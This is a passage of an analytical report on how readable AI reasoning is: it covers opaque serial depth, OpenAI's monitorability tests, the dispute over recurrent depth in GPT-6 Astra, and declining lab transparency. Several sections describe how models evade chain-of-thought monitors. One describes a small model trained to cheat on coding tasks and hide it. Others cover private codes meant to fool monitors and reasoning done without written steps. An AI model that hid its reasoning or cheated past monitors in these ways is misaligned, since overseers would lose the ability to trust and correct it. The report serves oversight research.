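Counting layers is a rough measure, because one layer may do far more than another. Three Google DeepMind researchers, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), propose a more exact one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's computation into simple operations that take at most two inputs each. The opaque serial depth is the number of operations in the longest chain between one readable point and the next.

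They illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a number and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two operations.
- Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies the four results it receives, which it can do all at once, so this counts as one operation. Adding the four products takes two, because the unit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Applying the function takes one more, for a total of four.
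- The output multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, so it takes three.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper limits on depth of 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds just eight operations to the smallest model's limit. If a model is instead designed to carry unreadable numbers forward from token to token, its depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

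The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, an experimental Google model, revises a draft over many steps instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if the intermediate drafts are counted as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are counted as readable. A lab could therefore make its model look more transparent by assuming the drafts are readable.

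*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed rule for deciding which points in a model's computation count as readable. A point counts only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. Almost every token must keep a meaning that comes from that early training, and the developer must not have repurposed the tokens to encode some other kind of data. By this measure, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. Latent reasoning could increase it greatly.

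A lab can calculate this figure before it trains a model, which would make it convenient to use in an agreement. But the figure doesn't reflect most later training, so a model whose reasoning has become gibberish can score as well as one that writes clear English. A lab could also get around the rule by building a latent-reasoning model for internal use and training an ordinary-looking one on its outputs. Sheffield and colleagues think the second model might inherit some of the dangers of the first, and suggest that labs disclose when they do this.

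### Measuring the monitorability tax

A lab that wants to know what readable reasoning costs first needs a way to measure monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company's summary of its paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They are of three kinds:

1. Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour.
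2. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, and check whether a monitor can tell which one the model used.
3. Outcome tests check whether a monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes this as the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 0. A monitor that decides by coin toss would score 0.25.

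Intervention tests need care because a model may not need the hint it receives. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts a result as caused by the hint only if the model would not have produced it otherwise. If a hint raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 60%, at least a third of the correct answers depend on the hint. A monitor that attributes a quarter of the correct answers to the hint has found three-quarters of the minimum it should have found. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score of this kind to test models with recurrent depth. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score, so other labs can run much of OpenAI's suite themselves.

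OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, though monitorability was weak on some tests, including one of whether monitors could recognise reasoning about flattering the user. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* had raised the concern that more reinforcement learning would make reasoning drift away from readable language. OpenAI did not find this in the two large training runs it examined, where monitorability rose early and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI did not rule out a decline at larger scales.

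OpenAI tested how size affects monitorability by training a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each with different amounts of reasoning. When a small model reasoned for long enough to match a large model that reasoned briefly, the small model was easier to monitor. A large model does more computing for every token, so more of its thinking can take place in its layers rather than in its written reasoning.

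The small model needed more computing in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computing the monitorability tax. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a model one-tenth its size needs 15,000. If the computing needed per token is proportional to the model's size, the small model uses 50% more. The tax can also take the form of lower performance. A lab with spare computing could get slightly better results by letting the large model think for longer, or slightly worse but much more readable results by switching to the small one.

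These costs are part of *d*, the advantage that a lab in the two-lab game gains by cutting transparency. OpenAI's experiment probably understates them for some products, because it did not count the time users spend waiting, and a model that writes 15 times as many tokens may be much slower. The evidence is also limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern well. OpenAI also measured performance on the same kinds of tasks it had used in training, so the trade-off might differ on other tasks.

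A lab may be able to limit the extra computation to suspicious cases by asking the model follow-up questions only then. OpenAI tried questions such as whether the model had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the reply. This made the models easier to monitor, especially if they had reasoned little the first time. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less, because models revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers. By the time a lab asks, though, an agent may already have acted.

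### Better models need to write less

OpenAI's 2025 experiment compared models of different sizes. Its broader study of November 2026 measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control the contents of its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase that control. Some design changes improve reasoning without written steps, but so does lower perplexity.

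Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The purpose of pretraining is to reduce perplexity, so it is about the closest thing the field has to a measure of ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing down their reasoning. This is probably because better-trained models get more done in each layer, so they need to write down fewer intermediate steps.

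Models have quickly become better at solving hard problems without writing out their working. UK AISI tests this ability with mathematics problems and measures difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news service, gives results of about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the earlier models tested. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are. They do not show how long Astra took, or that it could plan a 40-minute cyberattack without written reasoning. Still, the nearly sevenfold rise makes it less safe to assume that a model has to write out its reasoning on difficult tasks.

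UK AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at avoiding monitors in tests. The December results support a forecast that Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues made in May in *Loss of Oversight*. Drawing on 25 interviews with experts, they expected AI oversight to erode unless someone intervened.

The jump from 6 to 40 minutes could come partly from better pretraining and partly from recurrent depth, a design that Astra reportedly uses and that has caused a public dispute. The UK AISI comparison cannot show how much each contributed. But OpenAI's study links both to reasoning without written steps, so there is little reason to expect that removing recurrent depth would return models to their earlier level.

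### What an agreement on design would leave out

Even if every lab kept a promise to avoid recurrent depth and latent reasoning, models could still become harder to monitor. Opaque serial depth would grow only slowly, but better pretraining would let models do more within that depth. Consider three harmful plans that would take a skilled person 10 minutes, 30 minutes and five hours to work out. A model that can manage six minutes' worth of reasoning without writing has to write down part of its reasoning for each plan. A model with the same design but better pretraining might manage 40 minutes' worth, and would then have to write down reasoning only for the five-hour plan.

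The agreement would still be useful. Some problems need a long chain of steps, and a limit on depth stops even a very well-trained model from solving them without writing out its reasoning. Latent reasoning could remove that limit all at once. But the agreement would only slow the loss of monitorability, and if labs also agreed to stop improving pretraining, they would give up much of what they compete on.

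A more complete agreement would set a minimum level of monitorability and let each lab decide how to reach it. One lab might use smaller models that think for longer, and another might train its models to write more informative reasoning. The agreement would need tests that labs could not easily game and a way for outsiders to check the results. Labs would also have to accept that a model might fail the test even if nobody did anything wrong.

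A decline in monitorability that begins with ordinary progress can still become a race to the bottom. Suppose a lab notices that its models are becoming harder to read and knows it could prevent this by accepting the monitorability tax, but decides not to because its rivals won't accept it either. The labs then face the prisoner's dilemma again, even though none of them chose an unreadable design.

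### Training monitorability back in

Anwar and colleagues offer some hope that keeping models easy to monitor need not require a large sacrifice. They added a stage of training that rewards a model for writing reasoning that helps a monitor predict its answer better than the monitor could from the question alone.

The method has the model attempt each problem several times and then compares the attempts. Suppose there are four attempts, and the first answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning but only 0.2 given the reasoning from each of the other three. Its average probability is 0.35. Ignoring an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely given any of the four attempts' reasoning, the reward would be 0. The training concentrates on the least informative attempts, so that the model cannot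 do well by improving reasoning that was already clear.

A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, such as using a harmless phrase to mean that it is about to cheat. To discourage this, the method penalises the model for changing which answers it gives after a given piece of reasoning. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool, as Bakker and Anwar (2026) stress in a blog post about the work.

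The researchers tried the method on the version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained for brevity. On science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while giving up 20% of the token savings from shorter reasoning. It recovered less on tests not used in training, with 42% on a broad exam and 24% on competition mathematics, where the model also gave up more of the savings. These figures are for only one model.

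A harder test used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers had trained to cheat on coding problems and hide it from a monitor. It cheated 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of those cases. After the new training, the model cheated 26.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those cases while falsely flagging 3.9% of honest attempts. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught more of the cheating, but it also falsely flagged a fifth of honest attempts, and the model solved fewer than half as many problems correctly.

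That is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Both models were much less capable than frontier models. The researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning, but they found no meaningful increase in this ability on science questions.

The method also changes what a model writes without removing its ability to think without writing. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem in its layers can still do so after this training, even if it usually shows its work. Better training may therefore keep the chain of thought useful for everyday monitoring, even as it gets harder to make the stronger argument that a model could not have planned something difficult without leaving a trace.

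## Did OpenAI's Astra start a race away from readable reasoning?

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the company had built the model with recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that recurrent depth is commercially attractive because it lets a lab get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Many businesses were already complaining about the cost of frontier models, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*.

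There is no public figure for how much Astra gains. In research cited by Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos*, a looped model with 770 million parameters matched an ordinary model with 1.3 billion, using about 40% fewer parameters. The looped model saves less computation than that, because it runs its looped layers several times for every token.

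Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn the choice was "potentially reckless" because investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

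OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied the same night. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" that confused reporting might start. He said OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a computational depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that he did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputed that the technique had made Astra's thinking less transparent, and said it had not intended the model to write out less of its reasoning.

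The critics objected that recurrent depth had made Astra itself harder to monitor and, separately, that OpenAI had made the technique respectable, so rivals would take it further. Pachocki's number is relevant mainly to the first objection.

### Did the design make Astra harder to monitor?

Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's own tests. People dispute how much of the added difficulty comes from Astra's design. Pachocki said monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

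His depth figure rules out the worst fears. GPT-4, released in 2023, could not do much in one pass, so a model at most twice as deep still has to write down much of its reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post written before the model's release, repeats the argument that running 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, similarly says that Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice, works roughly like a model twice its size.

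But even doubling the depth may have a large effect. The forum post cites research suggesting that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. If that held for Astra, doubling the depth would double that difficulty about 2.6 times, making the hardest problem it could solve this way about six times as hard. The true effect is probably smaller, because looped layers reuse the same parameters, and the post's author has little confidence in the 1.3 figure. The post also gives a more reassuring rough estimate, that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests.

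The figure is also hard to use. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot turn the comparison into a number, and the figure doesn't show how Astra differs from Sol. OpenAI found in November that some design changes improve reasoning without written text. The company could learn more by training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, and comparing how easy they are to monitor. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is reasonable to believe that the design was not the main cause of Astra's decline, but not to rule out that it contributed.

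### Would rivals take the technique further?

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Hashim writes that some researchers think no company should take even a small step in that direction, because they want a norm that labs never trade monitorability for performance.

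A looped model is also unusually easy to deepen. Greenblatt compared the number of loops to a dial that OpenAI might have set low for now but could turn up later. In the four-layer toy model, running the two middle layers 30 times instead of three would lengthen the longest hidden run from 8 steps to 62 without adding any parameters. An ordinary transformer cannot gain depth this way after training, and a deeper one is slower and more expensive to train. Pachocki's statement was about the current depth of OpenAI's models and left open whether Astra would work better with more loops.

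Research on smaller models is mixed on whether adding loops keeps helping. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with 32 loops on average and still worked well with 64. Other looped models become unpredictable when run for more loops than they had in training. The larger models in this literature have used fewer loops. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters, uses two. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes this as a reason to worry less about models with hundreds of loops, but acknowledges that results at this scale may not carry over to a frontier model. If extra loops soon stop improving performance, competition will not push labs very far from readable reasoning.

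A taboo on recurrence has a big advantage over a limit on depth because it is easy to state. Once one lab has increased depth by a factor of two, the next can argue that a factor of three is not very different. But the taboo would forbid a shallow looped model while allowing an ordinary transformer of the same depth. If forbidding such models prevents little harm, labs have an excuse to ignore the taboo in the cases that matter.

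OpenAI was not the first to use looping. Loopie appeared in July 2026, and Raschka described Nanbeige's design about two months before the dispute. Astra was new evidence that a leading lab considered looping worthwhile in its best model, which probably influences other leading labs more than a small model does.

### How a rumour can start a race

Pachocki worried that rivals would react to something OpenAI had not done. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose a lab is 80% confident that its rival is keeping its models readable. The lab needs to be only two-thirds confident to do the same, so it does. Then a false news report lowers its confidence to 50%. The lab now expects −3.5 from keeping its transparency and −3 from cutting it, so it cuts. Its rival, which had not cut anything, now has good reason to follow, and both end up with −5.

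In the prisoner's dilemma, the report would change nothing, so Pachocki's fear makes most sense if he thinks at least some labs are holding back because they believe others are too.

The true part of a leak can also drive a race. A rival that learns that looping worked for Astra has more reason to spend money trying it, even if a later correction says the loops are shallow. Labs often have little more than guesswork to go on. Months before the Astra story, people speculated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a looped model, and an open-source project even proposed a design for it. Anthropic had not confirmed the speculation.

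Earlier disclosure would have helped with the false part. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published nine days after the leak, suggests what that disclosure might have looked like. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and have an outside body verify the figures. They could express it as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, which anyone can calculate. The outside body might not need to see the design, since interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers could be enough. Each company would also publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability.

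If OpenAI had done this before September, reporters and rivals could have compared the leak with a checked figure. Instead they had a social media post from an executive with an obvious interest in calming people down. Redwood also wants companies to disclose whether a design could allow much more hidden reasoning than it does now, which would have answered Greenblatt's question about the dial. Redwood accepts that companies would give away some intellectual property. But disclosure would not have removed the worry about precedent, and an official announcement might even have made the technique look more respectable than the leak did.

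OpenAI had been asked for something similar before. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* urged developers to evaluate and report how easy their models are to monitor, and Pachocki co-wrote it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI did much of this when it published Astra's monitorability results with the model, but the design came out only through a leak.

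### What Pachocki says one company cannot do

Pachocki (2026) gave a longer explanation on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*, which calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its models' good behaviour extends beyond the situations covered in training. This monitoring depends on leaving the reasoning alone, which is mainly why OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

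He writes that the company's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", and gives three reasons:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, so it is harder to keep training pressure away from the reasoning.
2. Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
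3. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

Recurrent depth is not on the list. Its absence is convenient for OpenAI, because the company's choice of design matters less if monitoring was going to weaken anyway. But OpenAI relies so heavily on monitoring that the admission is awkward, which makes it more believable. Pachocki is hopeful that researchers can improve monitoring, partly by training monitors to read a model's internal numbers as well as its text. He still expects the level of confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more.

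Pachocki also says in the essay that OpenAI is steering its research towards AI that improves itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he stresses that he does not think the field as a whole should greatly speed up this research. He writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he believes broader measures are necessary. He wants governments, international bodies or a network of outside auditors to enforce safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

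Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. A lab that accepts this argument has a reason to keep going whenever it thinks its rivals will. He warns against using the argument as an excuse for recklessness, but he does not say in the essay how much monitorability OpenAI would give up before stopping. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says only that it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

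### What other labs had done by December

Anthropic reported a similar decline in December. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey links the general problem to models becoming more capable, which supports Pachocki's explanation. Anthropic is responding by putting more work into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These methods could partly make up for the loss of readable reasoning, but they could also make it easier for a lab to stop worrying about readability.

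Google DeepMind made its clearest contribution before the dispute, when its researchers proposed the depth measure that Redwood later adopted. During the dispute, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability there, said in a personal capacity that he was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but was worried about a gradual slide towards many loops.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have announced a frontier model with recurrent depth by early December, or to have publicly renounced the technique. OpenAI has not renounced it either. The known looped models from open-weight developers came out before the Astra report, so Astra cannot have prompted them. This is only weak evidence that no race has begun, because labs rarely publish their designs and Astra's became public only because someone disclosed it. A lab that changed course in September also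 might not have finished a model by December.

### Does Astra meet the test?

A race to the bottom requires a fall in standards. Astra's monitorability fell, but it is less clear that OpenAI broke a shared rule. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing a design, but did not ask them to rule out recurrence. OpenAI says it kept the depth low to preserve monitorability, which is consistent with that request. Adler's red line was an expectation among safety researchers that no company had formally agreed to.

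There is little evidence that competition caused the decline. Cheaper performance helps a lab compete, but a lab with no rivals would want it too, and nobody has published internal documents showing that OpenAI chose the design because of a competitor. If Pachocki is right, most of the decline came from making the model better in ordinary ways. Competition may well explain the speed of that progress, but that is a much broader claim than that labs are racing to abandon readable reasoning. Astra might still have started such a race, but no rival is known to have followed it. The clearest sign would be another lab releasing a more deeply looped model and citing OpenAI's example.

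There is better evidence that at least some leaders of these companies would prefer a higher common standard. Pachocki, who runs research at OpenAI, publicly asked for one just after the company released the disputed model. His colleagues do not all agree on what the standard should protect. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that written reasoning was always too fragile to build long-term safety on, and that labs would be making a mistake if they coordinated around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that labs shouldn't break a method just because it will eventually fail, while it is still useful and nothing has replaced it.

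## Have labs disclosed less and tested less as competition has grown?

Labs choose what to publish and how long to test, so it should be easier to find out whether rivals influenced these decisions than whether they influenced monitorability, which can fall without anyone choosing to lower it. Several groups of researchers now score labs on these decisions, and some labs describe in their policies how competitors affect them.

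### The fall in the transparency index

The longest-running measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses, and all frontier models are of this kind. The index sets 100 yes-or-no criteria for a company and its main model, and gives one point for each criterion the company meets. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, divide the criteria into three groups:

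- 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power.
- 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release.
- 36 cover its use, such as how the company enforces its rules and whether it reports incidents.

A company can submit a report that addresses each criterion. If it declines, the researchers may compile one from public documents. Two researchers then score every item separately, resolve any disagreements and give the company a chance to object. In 2025 the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 items.

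The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) highlights Meta, which lost nearly half its points, and the French developer Mistral, which lost two-thirds. The table shows eight of the nine companies that appeared in both years. The ninth, AI21 Labs, lost fewer than 10 points and ended on 66.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
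|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The drop in the average exaggerates the decline, because the four companies that joined the index in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only about 22 points. The nine companies that appeared in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall about a third as large as the published one. The fall was much steeper among the frontier labs OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose average fell from 52 to 38. The average of the other five hardly moved, because IBM and Writer gained roughly what Mistral lost.

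The criteria also changed. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing any less. How the researchers got their information also matters. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high in 2025 as those that left the work to the researchers, and Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own that year.

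The strongest evidence of a decline is that companies stopped publishing specific facts they used to disclose. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider a year later. Meta used to disclose how many chips it used for training, but later gave only the type of chip and the total hours. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems caught people who broke its usage rules, but it gave much less detail in the card for o3, a 2025 model. Companies also became less willing to report to outside researchers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies the researchers approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

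So these labs became less open, though the index cannot show exactly by how much. Most of what they withheld was about how they build models. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for training data, computing and other inputs. Both met 60% of the criteria on risks, compared with an average of 32% for all companies. They also met 80% of the criteria on safeguards built into the model, compared with an average of 37%. Google and Meta each met only 20% of the criteria on risks.

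Raising a score doesn't always improve safety, either. One criterion rewards a company for letting users read its model's intermediate reasoning, which OpenAI hides mainly so that it stays useful for monitoring the model.

A 2026 edition does not appear to have come out by early December. The latest scores are for models such as o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4, which the labs have since replaced several times.

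### More recent grades

The nearest substitute for 2026 is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra. The index uses 35 measures from the previous edition (winter 2025) and two new ones.

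Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's at C. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI fell from D to F. On information sharing alone, Anthropic (B+), OpenAI (B−) and Google DeepMind (B−) scored higher than they did overall, while Meta scored the same (D+). These grades show little sign of a general collapse in disclosure during the first half of 2026.

These grades are the opinions of a small panel, and they cover more than transparency. The two new measures concern safety incidents and military use, so a company's overall grade could fall even if it published as much as before. The information-sharing grade also depends on a company's stance on safety regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, so a lab can lose marks for its political positions without withholding any information.

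*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents, many of them built by other companies on a frontier lab's model. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 and no third-party testing data for 23. Thirteen operated at the highest levels of autonomy, but developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those.

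Agent developers often rely on the system card for the underlying model. Leon Staufer, who led the work, objects that much of an agent's behaviour comes from the tools, memory and rules that the developer adds. A model that is safe in conversation might behave quite differently once it can read a user's email and spend money.

The agent index covers the end of 2025, and its selection rules differ from the previous edition's, so it cannot show whether disclosure was falling. But frontier labs were not the least transparent developers in the index. The only four agents with their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

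### How long do testers get?

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models, where it had once given them months, and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. That same month, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described a growing role for "scalable evaluations", automated tests that a company can run on every new version. These tests can be run far more often than a team of experts could test a model, but they mostly find the problems their designers thought to look for.

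Axios reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to test models. By then, testers also seemed able to do less with each day. They often had to share one connection to a model, with a limit on use. Larger tests needed more computing, and when a model recognised a test or cheated on it, testers were unsure what the result meant. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, said someone had asked him for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about secret software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

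Some of these problems would exist even if labs were in no hurry. But Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, says the short testing periods, limited access and high costs all result from labs letting testers in voluntarily. A lab that had to give testers enough access would have to plan its release around them.

Neither news report is strong evidence of how much testing time has fallen. Both rely largely on unnamed sources, and Axios does not say which labs shortened their testing periods. Testers also have an interest in getting more time. If every system card gave the dates when each outside group had access to the model, anyone could check the trend, and labs would not have to reveal any secrets about how the model works.

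Less time per tester doesn't necessarily mean less testing overall. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in 2026 because OpenAI used a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside groups. For example, a lab that once invited one group for a month might now invite five groups for a week each. That could find more kinds of problems, but it would be worse at finding one that takes three weeks to notice.

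A lab can also test less often for reasons unrelated to speed. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum gap between its rounds of safety evaluations from three months to six. According to the company's log of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished one round three days late in order to do the tests better, and it wanted to avoid rushed work in future. The small delay makes this explanation believable, but models can change a great deal in six months.

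### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, another name for a system card, until mid-April. Stanford HAI says the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta released Llama 4 in April without a technical report, although it had published a detailed one for Llama 2.

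A model card published three weeks late is of little use to people who have already started using the model, but it can still help researchers and regulators. A short delay is much less serious than never running the tests. It is unclear in either case whether the company was trying to beat a rival, wanted to keep something secret or was disorganised.

Both companies appear to have published model cards more regularly since then. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns labs' cards into trading cards so that readers can compare them, includes at least two of Google's Gemini 3 models, three of Meta's recent Muse models, and nine OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that publishing a card has become normal, even for the company that skipped a report in 2025, though the collection does not show whether each card came out on time.

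### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs have also changed what they promise to do when a model is dangerous. Several safety frameworks now let a lab relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The argument is that the lab's safeguards would then prevent less harm, because someone refused help with a weapon could get it from the competitor's model.

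A clause that releases a lab from its promises when a competitor is careless may be sensible for that lab, but if every lab has one, a single careless company can release all the others. The reasoning is that of a stag hunt, in which each player cooperates only if it expects the others to.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements." It sets itself four conditions:

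1. It must "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed".
2. It must "publicly acknowledge" the adjustment.
3. It must conclude that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
4. It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the rival's.

The fourth condition limits how far standards can fall. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, every lab was at 8, and one dropped to 3, OpenAI could go down to 4 but not to 3 or below. It could therefore never become the least careful lab or start another round of cuts, although it could still give up half its protection. The third condition might prevent that, but it depends on a judgement about the total risk in the world, which is very hard to measure. Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the four conditions, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI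 had used the clause.

OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers, with a board committee overseeing the decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to take that power away from its leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. But when OpenAI published a separate document to meet its legal obligations, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

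The 2025 rewrite also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, though this had little to do with rivals. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critical post, attributes the removal to OpenAI's belief that persuasion is an ordinary and reversible kind of harm, and argues that the company is underestimating the danger.

Google DeepMind included a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some protections do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because Google DeepMind could decline to adopt protections if others had not adopted them, even if no rival had released anything dangerous. Google DeepMind has since extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models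 inside the company. The Future of Life Institute welcomed those additions, but said it was still unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a model independently of the company's executives.

### What Anthropic changed

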